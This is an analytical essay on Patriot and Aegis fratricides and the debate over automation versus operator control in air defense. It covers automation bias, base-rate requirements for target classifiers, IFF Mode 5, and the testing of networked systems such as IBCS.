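Two official American reviews of the Patriot shootdowns recommended giving operators more control. Supporters of autonomy can accept much of the reviews' evidence and still conclude that the remedy is more automation, because the operators had supervised the system badly.

### What the Defense Science Board recommended

From August 2003 to June 2004, a Defense Science Board task force studied Patriot's performance in Iraq. Patriot units had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The task force counted eight of those engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success.

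The task force complained that Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software were suited to a different kind of war. A largely automatic protocol, with operators trained to trust the software, makes sense when an enemy fires many missiles at once, but in Iraq there were few missiles and many friendly aircraft. The task force called for "more operator involvement and control", which would require changes to the software, displays and training. In passages from the classified full report that Hawley quotes, it asked for a "man-in-the-loop" philosophy and for training scenarios with surprises the crews had not been briefed on.

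The task force also expected later wars to be harder, with Patriot crews facing missiles and aircraft at the same time. Operators would then have more reason to check the software's labels and less time to do it.

The defense analyst Paul Scharre writes in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) that the battery that shot down the Tornado already required human approval for each engagement. If he is right, switching more batteries to semi-automatic mode would not by itself have saved that aircraft, because the operators would still have believed the symbol on the screen.

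### How crews came to trust the software

Hawley's explanation of that belief began with a request from Major General Michael Vane, who commanded Fort Bliss, the home of Army air defense. Vane was worried by what he called operators' "lack of vigilance" and "absolute trust in automation". He wanted an explanation of how the Army had reached a point where the engagements were almost inevitable, not another minute-by-minute account of them. Hawley's team studied the question through the summer and fall of 2004, partly by watching crews train.

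Hawley traces the problem to Patriot's designers, who automated what they could and left the remaining tasks to the operators. They paid little attention to what those tasks were or whether people could reasonably perform them. Developers then gradually added more automation over 25 years. Operators who had once controlled engagements now supervised a computer, but the Army kept training and testing them much as before.

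Prewar tests had exposed the classification errors, but the warnings did not reach the crews. Developers assumed that operators would make up for the software's mistakes, but the Army never tested whether they could. After the 1991 Gulf War, it also reduced its crews' experience and training, as Hawley wrote in 2017. The remaining training was mostly drills. Crews that mastered them were considered ready for combat, though the drills gave them little practice in doubting the display. The Army's board of inquiry judged Patriot "too lethal" a weapon for crews with so little training.

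According to Hawley, the result was automation bias. He puts little of the blame on the operators, who did what the Army had taught them.

Developers kept looking for technical fixes. Hawley mentions greater use of artificial intelligence and "non-cooperative target recognition", which means identifying an aircraft without relying on a reply from its transponder. He objects that the total system, hardware and crew together, remained unreliable at classifying and identifying tracks. A better classifier might well have saved the Tornado, and Hawley's argument does not rule one out. But until developers had one that worked, the crews needed to know the faults of the one they were using.

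This account is persuasive, though it rests on only two shootdowns. The 2003 crews also differed in how much they trusted the software. According to Riggs, one crew checked its data and did not fire on the second F/A-18, and another held fire when 15 false missiles appeared. The first crew had more time than the crew that fired, and the second knew that Patriot had just killed a friendly pilot. So crews in the same force could doubt the system when circumstances helped them.

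Hindsight is less of a concern because Hawley had warned the Army in an unpublished 1992 paper about relying on automation in air defense. He says a warrant officer on the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. But Hawley writes that human factors specialists can foresee only the kinds of errors that people and automation will make together, not when or how many will occur. His account therefore cannot show how many friendly aircraft better training would have saved.

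### A test of the repairs

The Army tried to fix both the software and the way people used it. A new version, Post-Deployment Build 6 (PDB-6), addressed many of the deficiencies found in Iraq. The Army also added a Fire Coordination Center, similar in concept to the combat information center on an Aegis cruiser, to the battalion command post. If the center worked, the decision to fire would move there from the two people in a battery's van. The Army had to find out whether the center gave its staff a better picture of the airspace and whether they could use it fast enough.

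A Patriot unit trained on the new equipment from the fall of 2005 through the summer of 2006 and then took part in an operational test. Hawley's laboratory evaluated the human side. Its staff were alarmed before the test because the unit was completing its scheduled training events without reaching the required performance.

Hawley writes that fratricides (presumably simulated) and the conditions that lead to them were "still all-too-frequent" during the test, though he gives no count. Those conditions included lost network connections, dropped tracks and cases where the system matched a report to the wrong track. The Army Evaluation Center concluded that PDB-6 required more of operators than the Army's training standard prepared them for. According to Hawley, the people who requested the software's release to units mostly ignored these problems.

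This test is weak evidence against either remedy. New software and closer human oversight, used together, did not stop the errors, but the crews were badly prepared, and Hawley's team thought this undermined any judgment of the software or the new center. To separate the causes, the Army would have needed to test well-trained and poorly trained crews on both the old and the new software. A supporter of autonomy could also fairly ask for a run in which the software made every firing decision alone, because without it nobody can tell whether the people in the test prevented more mistaken shots than they caused.

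Hawley reports that by 2017 the Army had added oversight to Patriot's chain of command, trained crews on incidents like those of 2003, and taught them to question the system's classifications, but had not lengthened training much. Similar incidents still occurred in tests of later software, especially when events departed from the script and operators faced something they had not practiced.

### If people are poor supervisors, why keep them?

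Supporters of autonomy can best reply with Hawley's own evidence. He recommended better supervisory control in 2007, but ten years later he wrote that people are "very poor" at it. He now thinks it is, in many respects, unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

Vane described the supervisor's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People cannot watch closely for long when nothing unusual happens. An operator with little to do also loses track of the situation, so he notices problems late and takes time to catch up. His skills fade too. Simulators only partly solve this, because the extreme situations that most need a person are also the hardest to train for. Adding a second person to supervise the first may not help, because both may be bored by the same screen. One alternative is to improve the machine until it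 needs no supervisor.

Hawley's evidence supports the first part of this reply better than the conclusion. Suppose a supervisor performs badly and catches only one in ten false missile labels. Without him, the one aircraft he saves would be lost, and so would the other nine. Removing him would make friendly aircraft safer only if his presence also did some harm.

Operator control may contribute to mistaken shootdowns in two ways. Operators can misunderstand the automation, as the tactical director seems to have done before the F/A-18 shootdown. Their presence can also make designers less careful. Patriot's developers tolerated a faulty classifier partly because they were counting on operators to catch its errors, and they might have tried harder to fix it if they had known nobody would be watching. This second effect is speculative, but it fits Hawley's history of the program. Operators can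 also delay or block shots at real missiles, which endangers the troops on the ground.

How much a supervisor adds depends on whether he knows anything the computer doesn't. Scharre counts three "separate, independent systems" that failed in the Tornado shootdown: the target identification software, the IFF and the human operator. To illustrate with invented rates, if three independent checks each failed once in 100 times, all three would fail together once in a million. But if the third check is a person who accepts nine out of ten wrong labels, all three would fail together about once in 11,000 times. The real risk was probably higher, because the three checks were not independent. The software treated a missing IFF reply as a sign of a missile, and the crew relied on the software.

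More monitoring would therefore not give operators more control. In 2007, Hawley defined effective control as soldiers being the real decision makers, and he said that uncritically accepting the machine's recommendations does not qualify. An operator who must find his own reasons for each shot has to stay involved. He also needs time and information, which the isolated battery that shot down the Tornado lacked.

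### The "dangerous middle ground"

Hawley calls systems between manual control and full, reliable automation a "dangerous middle ground." The machine does the routine work well enough that people stop practicing it, so they are poorly prepared when they have to step in at critical moments.

An engineer could try to leave the middle ground by moving toward either full automation or more operator control. Hawley does not recommend moving toward full automation, because he thinks the technology is too "brittle", meaning that it handles unusual or ambiguous situations badly. Removing the crew would not get a brittle system out of the middle ground, because the system would still need human help at the critical moment and nobody would be there to give it.

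This judgment dates from 2017, and software has improved a great deal since. Hawley's argument would be much weaker if a classifier proved reliable in combat conditions its designers had not foreseen. General progress in artificial intelligence makes such a classifier more plausible, but only tests on air defense data could show that one exists.

Hawley makes an exception for saturation attacks, in which an enemy fires so many ballistic missiles that people cannot deal with each one. The greater danger then is an operator who trusts the machine too little and keeps interfering. The Defense Science Board also accepted that heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic protocol.

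A person still has to know that an attack is real. The 15 false missiles on one battery's screen in April 2003 would have looked to the software much like the kind of attack automatic mode is meant for. If the system had switched itself to automatic whenever enough missiles appeared, it could have begun shooting at friendly aircraft. A person would need evidence from outside the battery, such as a satellite warning of launches, before changing the mode.

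A compromise that lets the machine fire at ballistic missiles and leaves decisions about aircraft to people would protect only the aircraft that the software recognizes as aircraft. Lieutenant White was killed under roughly this arrangement. The battery that shot him down had its automatic mode set for ballistic missiles, and Patriot had reported one.

Scharre objects to full automation for a different reason. He grants that a machine may make fewer mistakes than people, but in his later book *Army of None* he calls that comparison a "red herring". He argues that the important question is how much damage a failing weapon can do before anyone stops it. If one officer misjudges an ambiguous track, another in the same position might not, but every battery running the same faulty software will repeat the same mistake until somebody intervenes or the missiles run out.

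Scharre is right to worry about repeated errors, but "red herring" is too strong. A weapon's expected losses depend on both how often it fails and how much each failure destroys. A machine that failed a tenth as often as a crew but shot down five times as many aircraft in each failure would still destroy half as many in total. His argument works better as a warning about testing, because a failure rare enough to escape tests may also be the one that destroys several aircraft in a night.

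### The Navy's decision aid

After the Vincennes shootdown, the US Navy began a research program, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), to find ways to help officers decide for themselves. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes one of the program's main products, a set of displays for a ship's captain and tactical action officer.

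The program's researchers first watched experienced officers use the Navy's existing displays in simulated missions. Officers confused similar track numbers, such as 7003 and 7033. They also remembered a climbing aircraft as descending, the error that some of the Vincennes crew had made, or the reverse. Some kept their first assessment of a threat for the whole scenario, whatever they learned later, which is scenario fulfillment. The Vincennes crew was therefore not unusual in getting an aircraft's climb wrong, which supports Arkin's claim that people under pressure are prone to such mistakes.

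The designers deliberately left the decisions to the officers. Their aid arranged data the ship already had so that people could understand it quickly. A later version had an arrow beside each selected track's altitude to show whether the aircraft was climbing, and a plot of its height and distance over time. Another panel listed the evidence for and against the current assessment, along with the assumptions an officer had to make to accept it.

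The researchers tested an earlier, similar version of the aid with eight expert Navy teams in a simulator. Each team played four scenarios, two with the aid and two without it. The researchers varied the order so that practice would not favor one condition. The scenarios were peacekeeping missions in which many contacts, a good number of them highly ambiguous, appeared in a short time.

With the aid, teams sent significantly fewer messages to clarify the situation and identified significantly more of the critical contacts early. They also took significantly more defensive actions against imminent threats. Observers checked once a minute where the officers were looking and found them using the aid in 66 percent of the checks.

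Comparing each team with itself was a sensible design for so few teams, because it kept differences in skill between teams from distorting the result. But eight teams is a small sample, the researchers were testing displays that their own program had developed, and they could not tell which displays had helped.

None of these three measures counts mistaken shots at friendly or neutral aircraft, the outcome that matters most here. A crew that defends itself more readily against real threats might also fire more readily at an airliner. The earlier identification of critical contacts is evidence against this, but not proof. The drop in messages is also hard to interpret. Less talk might have helped on the Vincennes, where false reports that the airliner was descending spread by voice, but a firmer spoken warning might have saved the jet over the Red Sea.

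The program's researchers did not expect displays alone to be enough. In *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, Johnston, Paris and Smith set out plans to study the aid together with training. Combining the two also addresses Hawley's complaint that the Army improved equipment without preparing people to use it.

An aid like this would have suited the Vincennes, which already had the airliner's correct altitude, better than Patriot. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little information beyond a wrong label. Still, a panel of evidence might have made them more doubtful by showing that the missile label was based on a missing reply and a flight profile that fit very broad criteria, and that accepting it meant assuming an Iraqi aircraft had come close enough to launch. The crew had only about a minute to decide, so they would have needed to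 take this in at a glance.

### How Aegis and Patriot crews used automation

In *Army of None*, Scharre argues that the Navy and the Army had opposite attitudes to automation. He visited the Navy's Aegis training center in Dahlgren, Virginia, and interviewed its commander, Captain Pete Galluch. An Aegis ship can fire by itself in a setting called Auto-Special. Its other settings, including the misleadingly named "Auto SM", require a person to act before a missile launches. The crew can apply different settings to different threats with "doctrine statements", which are rules for how the ship's computer handles a given kind of track.

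| | Aegis, as Scharre describes it | Patriot in 2003, as Scharre describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the rules | The ship's own officers and senior enlisted sailors, before each deployment, with the captain's approval | Designers, years earlier |
| What the crew could adjust | A large set of rules, tailored to the region and the threat | A handful of operating modes |
| Who made the decision | The captain, or a tactical action officer with written authority | In the Tornado case, a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training |
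| Attitude to the automation | Use it when needed and keep a hand on the switch | Trust it |

Scharre concludes that Aegis automation reflects the intentions of the ship's crew, while Patriot's reflected those of its designers. A captain who approves the Aegis rules months before a battle can consider them calmly and test them. When crews arrive in a region, they run the rules with the weapons disabled to see whether any local traffic would make the ship fire. A similar trial in Kuwait might have shown which returning aircraft Patriot would label as missiles.

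Galluch's sailors showed Scharre several simulated engagements. They launched in well under a minute when people did every step, and in only a few seconds with Auto-Special. But the tactical action officer kept the firing key turned off until Galluch ordered the shot, and turned it off again as soon as the missile had launched.

Turning the key with Auto-Special active and a target in the system amounts to an order to fire. A mechanically similar trap caught the Patriot tactical director, but the sailors at Dahlgren knew what the key would do and used it accordingly.

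A demonstration at the Navy's own training center shows Aegis at its best, so it is weak evidence of how tired crews behave at sea. Hawley, whom Scharre also interviewed, still sees a real difference. He says Aegis crews use their system constantly and learn from the results, while deployed Patriot crews mostly monitor their scopes. Army commanders also have a reason not to make training harder, because their superiors judge them by how many qualified crews are ready.

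Scharre thinks more automation might have helped the Vincennes, so he does not treat Aegis as proof that more human control is always safer. He argues that a system running well-crafted doctrine should not have fired at an airliner that was on a commercial route and answering IFF, and he is probably right about that. But the captain fired on his own authority, and doctrine that withheld an automatic launch would not have stopped him. Automation could have saved Flight 655 only by changing his mind or blocking his shot.

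Scharre wrote in the book that Aegis ships had gone nearly thirty years without another incident like the Vincennes. In December 2024, another Aegis ship, the Gettysburg, shot down a friendly jet. Scharre had given a reason to expect something like this, which is that organizations with very good safety records learn from long experience of the conditions they work in, but navies spend most of their time at peace. The Gettysburg's crew faced a combination of enemy missiles, returning jets and failing equipment that ordinary operations had not prepared them for.

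Aegis's long record before 2024 is still impressive, but the ships had crews aboard. In the U.S. Army interview *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, Scharre rejects the claim that Aegis's ability to fire automatically means militaries already have experience with full autonomy. He says the comparable experiment would be to set the ship to Auto-Special, point it at enemy territory and have everybody get off.

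## How accurate a machine classifier would have to be

A machine that fired without a crew would have to be far more than 99.9 percent accurate at recognizing friendly aircraft, because they vastly outnumber enemy missiles. According to the Defense Science Board, coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in 30 days over Iraq in 2003, while Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles. The Board put the ratio at 4,000 friends to each enemy.

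### Four thousand friends for each missile

Take a hypothetical classifier that correctly labels 99 percent of missiles and mistakes only 0.1 percent of friendly aircraft for missiles. If 4,000 friendly aircraft and one missile pass its radar, it will almost certainly label the missile correctly, but it will also label about four of the aircraft as missiles. Bayes' rule gives the chance that any one of its missile labels is right:

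(0.99 × 1) / (0.99 × 1 + 0.001 × 4,000) = 0.99 / 4.99 ≈ 20 percent.

Catching the last 1 percent of missiles would hardly change this result. Almost everything depends on how often the classifier mislabels a friend.

| Friendly aircraft mislabeled as missiles | False missile labels per 4,000 friends | Share of missile labels that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 40 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 20% |
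| 1 in 10,000 | 0.4 | 71% |
| 2.75 in 100,000 | 0.11 | 90% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.04 | 96% |

The classifier would have to mislabel fewer than about 3 in 100,000 friendly aircraft as missiles for nine in ten of its missile labels to be right. That is roughly 36 times lower than an error rate of 0.1 percent.

The ratio of 4,000 to 1 is an average over a whole campaign, and the odds at a given moment can be much better or much worse. If a satellite has just detected a launch toward the battery, and a new track is equally likely to be a missile or a friend, 99.9 percent of the same classifier's missile labels will be right. The odds can also depend on the type of missile. The Board counted ballistic missiles, but Patriot labeled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile, and the Board's summary mentions no Iraqi attack with one. If there were none, any such label during the war was wrong, however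 accurate the classifier.

### Two errors in 41,000 flights

Hawley counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units during the war. Nine destroyed ballistic missiles and two were fratricides, a rate of 18 percent, which he calls unacceptable. The same two errors amount to one per 20,500 sorties. That rate is useful to a pilot about to take off, but a crew about to launch a missile would need the 18 percent figure.

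Patriot engaged nine real missiles, so even if it had shot down only one friendly aircraft, one engagement in ten would have been a fratricide. Getting that share down to 1 percent would have required no more than one mistaken shot in about 450,000 sorties, 11 times as many as the coalition flew in the whole campaign.

One in 20,500 is a natural standard for a machine meant to replace the crew, but it is uncertain because it rests on only two events. A system that averaged two fratricides per campaign would, by luck, have none in about one campaign in seven, and might then look faultless. The rate also leaves out mistaken labels that didn't lead to a shot. Crews held fire on some false missiles, so the software must have been wrong more often than the shootdowns suggest. To match the rate, an unmanned system that fired at everything it labeled a missile would need a classifier as reliable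 as the 2003 software and crews combined.

Sorties are also an awkward unit because many batteries can observe the same flight, each of them many times. With about 60 Patriot fire units deployed, the Board thought there could be millions of observations of friendly aircraft, so even very unlikely failures could cause a fratricide. If a classifier had an independent 0.1 percent chance of error each time it classified an aircraft, an aircraft classified 60 times would have about a 6 percent chance of being mislabeled at least once.

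Real errors are not that independent. An aircraft with a dead transponder will fail to answer every time, so 60 looks at it may provide little more information than one. Later looks can also correct a mistake, and the British board thought they probably would have done so with the Tornado. Some of the 41,000 sorties presumably never came within range of a Patriot battery, and if so, the risk to the rest was higher than one in 20,500. An advertised error rate therefore means little unless it specifies whether it is per look, per track or per flight. None of these rates covers a false track like the one Hawley blames for the loss of the F/A-18, because that track did not correspond to an aircraft that could be counted.

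### What silence is worth

The Board was not surprised that Mode 4 "performed very poorly" in Iraq, because the system had also done so in many training exercises. The Board was puzzled that the problem had never attracted enough support for a lasting fix. The public summary gives no failure rate, and the full report is classified.

Replies can be lost even when the transponder works. FlightGlobal lists the weaknesses of the older IFF system as limited range, interference from civil air traffic control, "garble" and multipath fading. Garble happens when replies from aircraft close together overlap. In multipath fading, a reply that bounces off the ground or sea arrives slightly after the direct one and can partly cancel it.

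A classifier designed for reliable transponders will overstate the threat if transponders often fail to reply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 missiles and 990 friendly aircraft are descending fast toward a battery, and that the missiles never reply. If the designers assumed that friendly aircraft fail to reply 1 percent of the time, they would expect about 10 silent aircraft alongside the 10 missiles, and the classifier would give each silent track a 50 percent chance of being a missile. If friendly aircraft actually fail to reply 20 percent of the time, 198 of them will be silent, and the true chance is about 5 percent.

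The designers could correct the assumption, and the classifier would then report 5 percent, which is a much weaker reason to fire. But if the recorded data looked the same for all 208 silent tracks, the classifier would still need more information to pick out the 10 missiles. Without it, the classifier would have to treat every track alike, and either shoot at 198 friends or let 10 missiles through.

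Most of the Board's proposals were ways to supply that information. Besides repairing Mode 4, it wanted safe return corridors for aircraft, so that an aircraft's position would be evidence of its identity. It also wanted air defense systems to share data, but found that the necessary communication links, and the ability to match tracks from different sensors, were "simply not there".

### More sensors and stricter thresholds

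A second source of identification can greatly reduce these errors. Suppose it clears 98 percent of the friends that the hypothetical classifier mislabels, and never clears a real missile. The error rate then falls from 100 to 2 in 100,000, and more than nine in ten missile labels are right, even with 4,000 friends for every missile. But if whatever causes the classifier's error also makes the second source fail half the time, 50 errors in 100,000 remain, and only a third of the missile labels are right.

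Sources that seem independent can fail at the same time. Link 16 and IFF use different signals, yet both were failing in the weeks before the Gettysburg shootdown. Air Force Times reports that the strike group had left the IFF failures essentially unaddressed. Defense-Aerospace adds that returning aircraft quickly saturated the air picture. Heavy traffic can strain several systems at once, and it also increases the number of friendly aircraft that could be misidentified.

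Designers can reduce false alarms without a new sensor by requiring stronger evidence before the classifier labels a track a missile, but the classifier will then miss more missiles. Suppose it gives each track a score, and the scores of missiles and friends form two bell curves of equal width. Suppose also that it initially catches 99 percent of missiles and mislabels 0.1 percent of friends as missiles. Raising the score threshold until nine in ten of its missile labels are right would increase the share of missiles it misses from 1 percent to about 9 percent. The chance of missing at least one of nine missiles would rise from about 9 percent to about 55 percent.

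In Iraq, none of the missiles that Patriot engaged caused any damage or loss of life. A stricter threshold might have saved the Tornado but let some of those missiles through. Because the missiles might have carried chemical warheads, commanders could reasonably have rejected a stricter threshold. A classifier that separated missiles from aircraft more clearly would make it easier to protect aircraft without letting missiles through, and the newer tools are attempts to build one or to give it better data.

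### Mode 5

Mode 5 is designed to lose fewer replies than Mode 4. It spreads its signal over a wider range of frequencies, which DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, expected to reduce interference with civil IFF. Each transponder also waits a short random time before replying, so replies from neighboring aircraft are less likely to overlap. A "lethal interrogation" lets a shooter query the target immediately before releasing a weapon.

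The early tests went badly. In *Mark XIIA Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) Mode 5*, DOT&E reported that the Pentagon had no coherent plan for buying or testing the equipment, and that some of it might be ineffective in preventing fratricide. DOT&E also reported that the basic reply was considered vulnerable to spoofing, meaning an enemy might fake it, and that Navy tests had produced false targets. By 2009 the system was maturing, but DOT&E still listed false targets, reliability below the required level and "track swapping", which could attach a friend's identity to something else.

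Later results were better. The Navy's equipment met its performance thresholds, and the Navy approved full production in July 2012, though its software fixes still needed testing. In June 2013 American and allied forces tested equipment from several manufacturers together for two weeks off the US East Coast, and DOT&E listed transponders and interrogators that it found worked with one another. Compatibility was necessary, but compatible equipment can still lose replies. The Gettysburg had Mode 5, but its displays failed to show some replies.

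In the invented example of 1,000 descending tracks, a failure to reply to Mode 5 would mean a 90 percent chance of a missile only if friendly aircraft failed to reply no more than about once in 1,000 times. That failure rate has to include broken transponders, wrong codes and faults aboard the interrogating ship or battery, none of which a better signal can fix. It also leaves out airliners, which do not carry Mode 5.

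### Networks that share tracks

The Board expected Patriot to become a better-connected system called MEADS by about 2015. In 2025 the Army was still testing a network for its Patriot radars and launchers, the Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS). IBCS connects them to command posts and to Sentinel air-surveillance radars, and relays extend the network to distant units. The isolated battery near Camp Doha had to rely largely on its own radar, but a battery on this network does not have to.

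IBCS's accuracy in identifying aircraft is classified. The Army's first full operational test ran from August 2021 to October 2022 and included simulations, sustained operations with live aircraft and three missile flights. According to DOT&E's *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)*, the evaluators examined whether the system gave soldiers what they needed to detect, identify and engage threats, but the findings are in a classified report. The Army received permission for full production in April 2023. The following year, DOT&E was still asking the Army to complete and demonstrate the corrections recommended in that report.

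Problems with the simulation tools delayed the start of a follow-on test until June 2025. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) says the Army could not fully solve these problems and some of the simulated testing would have to be repeated in early 2026. DOT&E planned to classify its report on this test too.

The simulations matter because live tests cannot be large enough. Under a common statistical rule, if a system makes no errors in *n* independent trials, one can be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that a classifier mislabels fewer than 2.75 in 100,000 friendly aircraft, testers would need about 109,000 friendly flights without a single mistake, more than two and a half times the number flown over Iraq in 2003. Nobody will fly that many for a test, so most of the evidence has to come from simulation or from recordings of ordinary traffic. A simulation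 in which transponders fail less often than they do in reality would make the classifier look safer than it is.

The Army has publicized its successful interceptions. *U.S. Army Conducts Missile Flight Test with Integrated Battle Command System* (Pierce, 2025) reports that soldiers used IBCS against two maneuvering cruise missiles on 2 October 2025. *Army Successfully Demonstrates LTAMDS 360° Engagement Capability at White Sands Missile Range* (Ames, 2025) reports that in August a new radar called LTAMDS detected, tracked and classified a target standing in for an enemy aircraft or cruise missile, and IBCS directed a Patriot interceptor to destroy it. DOT&E had classified its own assessment of that radar in April and expected more testing in fiscal year 2026. These interceptions are evidence that the system can catch real threats, but they cannot show how often it would mislabel a friend,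 the rate that most affects the Bayes calculation.

The Navy has had sensor networks for longer, but DOT&E's 2026 report describes problems with one of them, CEC. In March 2025, three months after the Gettysburg shootdown, testers went aboard the USS Chosin, a cruiser of the same class, as it practiced tracking with a destroyer over CEC, which the Gettysburg also had. The exercises "revealed performance issues" in both CEC and Aegis, and mechanical and electrical problems aboard the Chosin cut the test short. DOT&E says it has too little data to judge how effective CEC is with the version of Aegis tested there, and does not expect the remaining CEC tests to finish before fiscal year 2028. It also reports that Aegis's displays and main radar continue to have reliability problems.

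None of DOT&E's public entries on IBCS, Aegis and CEC gives an error rate for identifying aircraft, so outsiders cannot check any claim that a modern system meets the standard of 3 in 100,000. An enemy could exploit a known weakness, which is a reason to keep such rates secret.

### Recognizing an aircraft from its echo

Mode 5 and Link 16 depend on the aircraft transmitting a signal. Non-cooperative recognition uses the radar echo, so it could help identify friendly aircraft whose transponders have failed.

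One method measures the target's length. A radar can separate two reflecting points along its line of sight if they are at least *c*/(2*B*) apart, where *c* is the speed of light and *B* is the pulse's bandwidth, the range of frequencies it contains. With a bandwidth of 300 megahertz, that distance is half a meter, so the nose, engine intakes and tail of an approaching aircraft return separate echoes. A Tornado is about 17 meters long, and an anti-radiation missile is typically four or five. The Airbus that the Vincennes shot down was nearly three times as long as an F-14. Another method detects the regular flicker that spinning engine blades add to the echo. The flicker can reveal the type of engine, and a ballistic missile doesn't produce it because it has no such blades.

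These methods address the confusion behind the Tornado and Vincennes shootdowns more directly than IFF does, but they have limits. A target seen from the side looks shorter to the radar, and the airframe can hide the engine blades. The radar also needs enough bandwidth and enough time on each target while it tracks dozens of others. An echo can show an aircraft's type without showing whose it is. Knowing the type would have been enough for the Tornado, which Patriot misclassified as a missile, but it would be of little use where both sides fly the same type, as the United States and Iran did with the F-14 in 1988.

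Hawley's doubts about this kind of recognition in Patriot date from 2007, so they are no guide to what a radar can do now.

### Classifiers that learn from examples

Engineers wrote Patriot's broad 2003 criteria by hand. A learned classifier instead derives its criteria from labeled examples of missiles and aircraft. It can combine many measurements, such as second-to-second changes in speed, descent and radar echo, and may find a narrow boundary between the two groups that no engineer would have thought to write down. Such a classifier is the most promising way to reduce false alarms without missing more missiles.

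Real missiles are rare, so engineers often train such a classifier on roughly equal numbers of missiles and aircraft to give it enough examples of each. Suppose it labels a track a missile with 99 percent confidence, or odds of 99 to 1. Those odds are correct only where missiles are as common as aircraft. Over Iraq, someone would have had to divide them by 4,000, which turns 99 percent into about 2.4 percent. The correction is easy to make, but a crew or firing program that received the raw score would greatly overestimate the chance that the track was a missile.

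Finding suitable training examples is harder. Nine ballistic missiles are far too few to learn from, so most examples of missiles have to come from tests, intelligence or simulation. Recordings of friendly aircraft are plentiful, but they will include few difficult cases, such as a friend with a dead transponder diving toward its base near a battery with no data link. If the engineers remove tracks without an IFF reply because nobody can confirm what they were, the classifier will learn that friends always reply. It will then repeat the mistake that Patriot's designers made, but without a written rule where a reviewer could find it.

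DOT&E's 2026 report lists artificial intelligence among the technologies that require the Pentagon to modernize its test facilities before it can credibly validate weapons. A credible test of an air defense classifier would include friendly aircraft that do not reply to identification queries, aircraft on landing approaches, false tracks from neighboring radars and data links that drop out, and would report errors separately for each group. If only one friendly flight in 100,000 in the test data did not reply, a classifier could mislabel half of those flights and still have excellent average accuracy.
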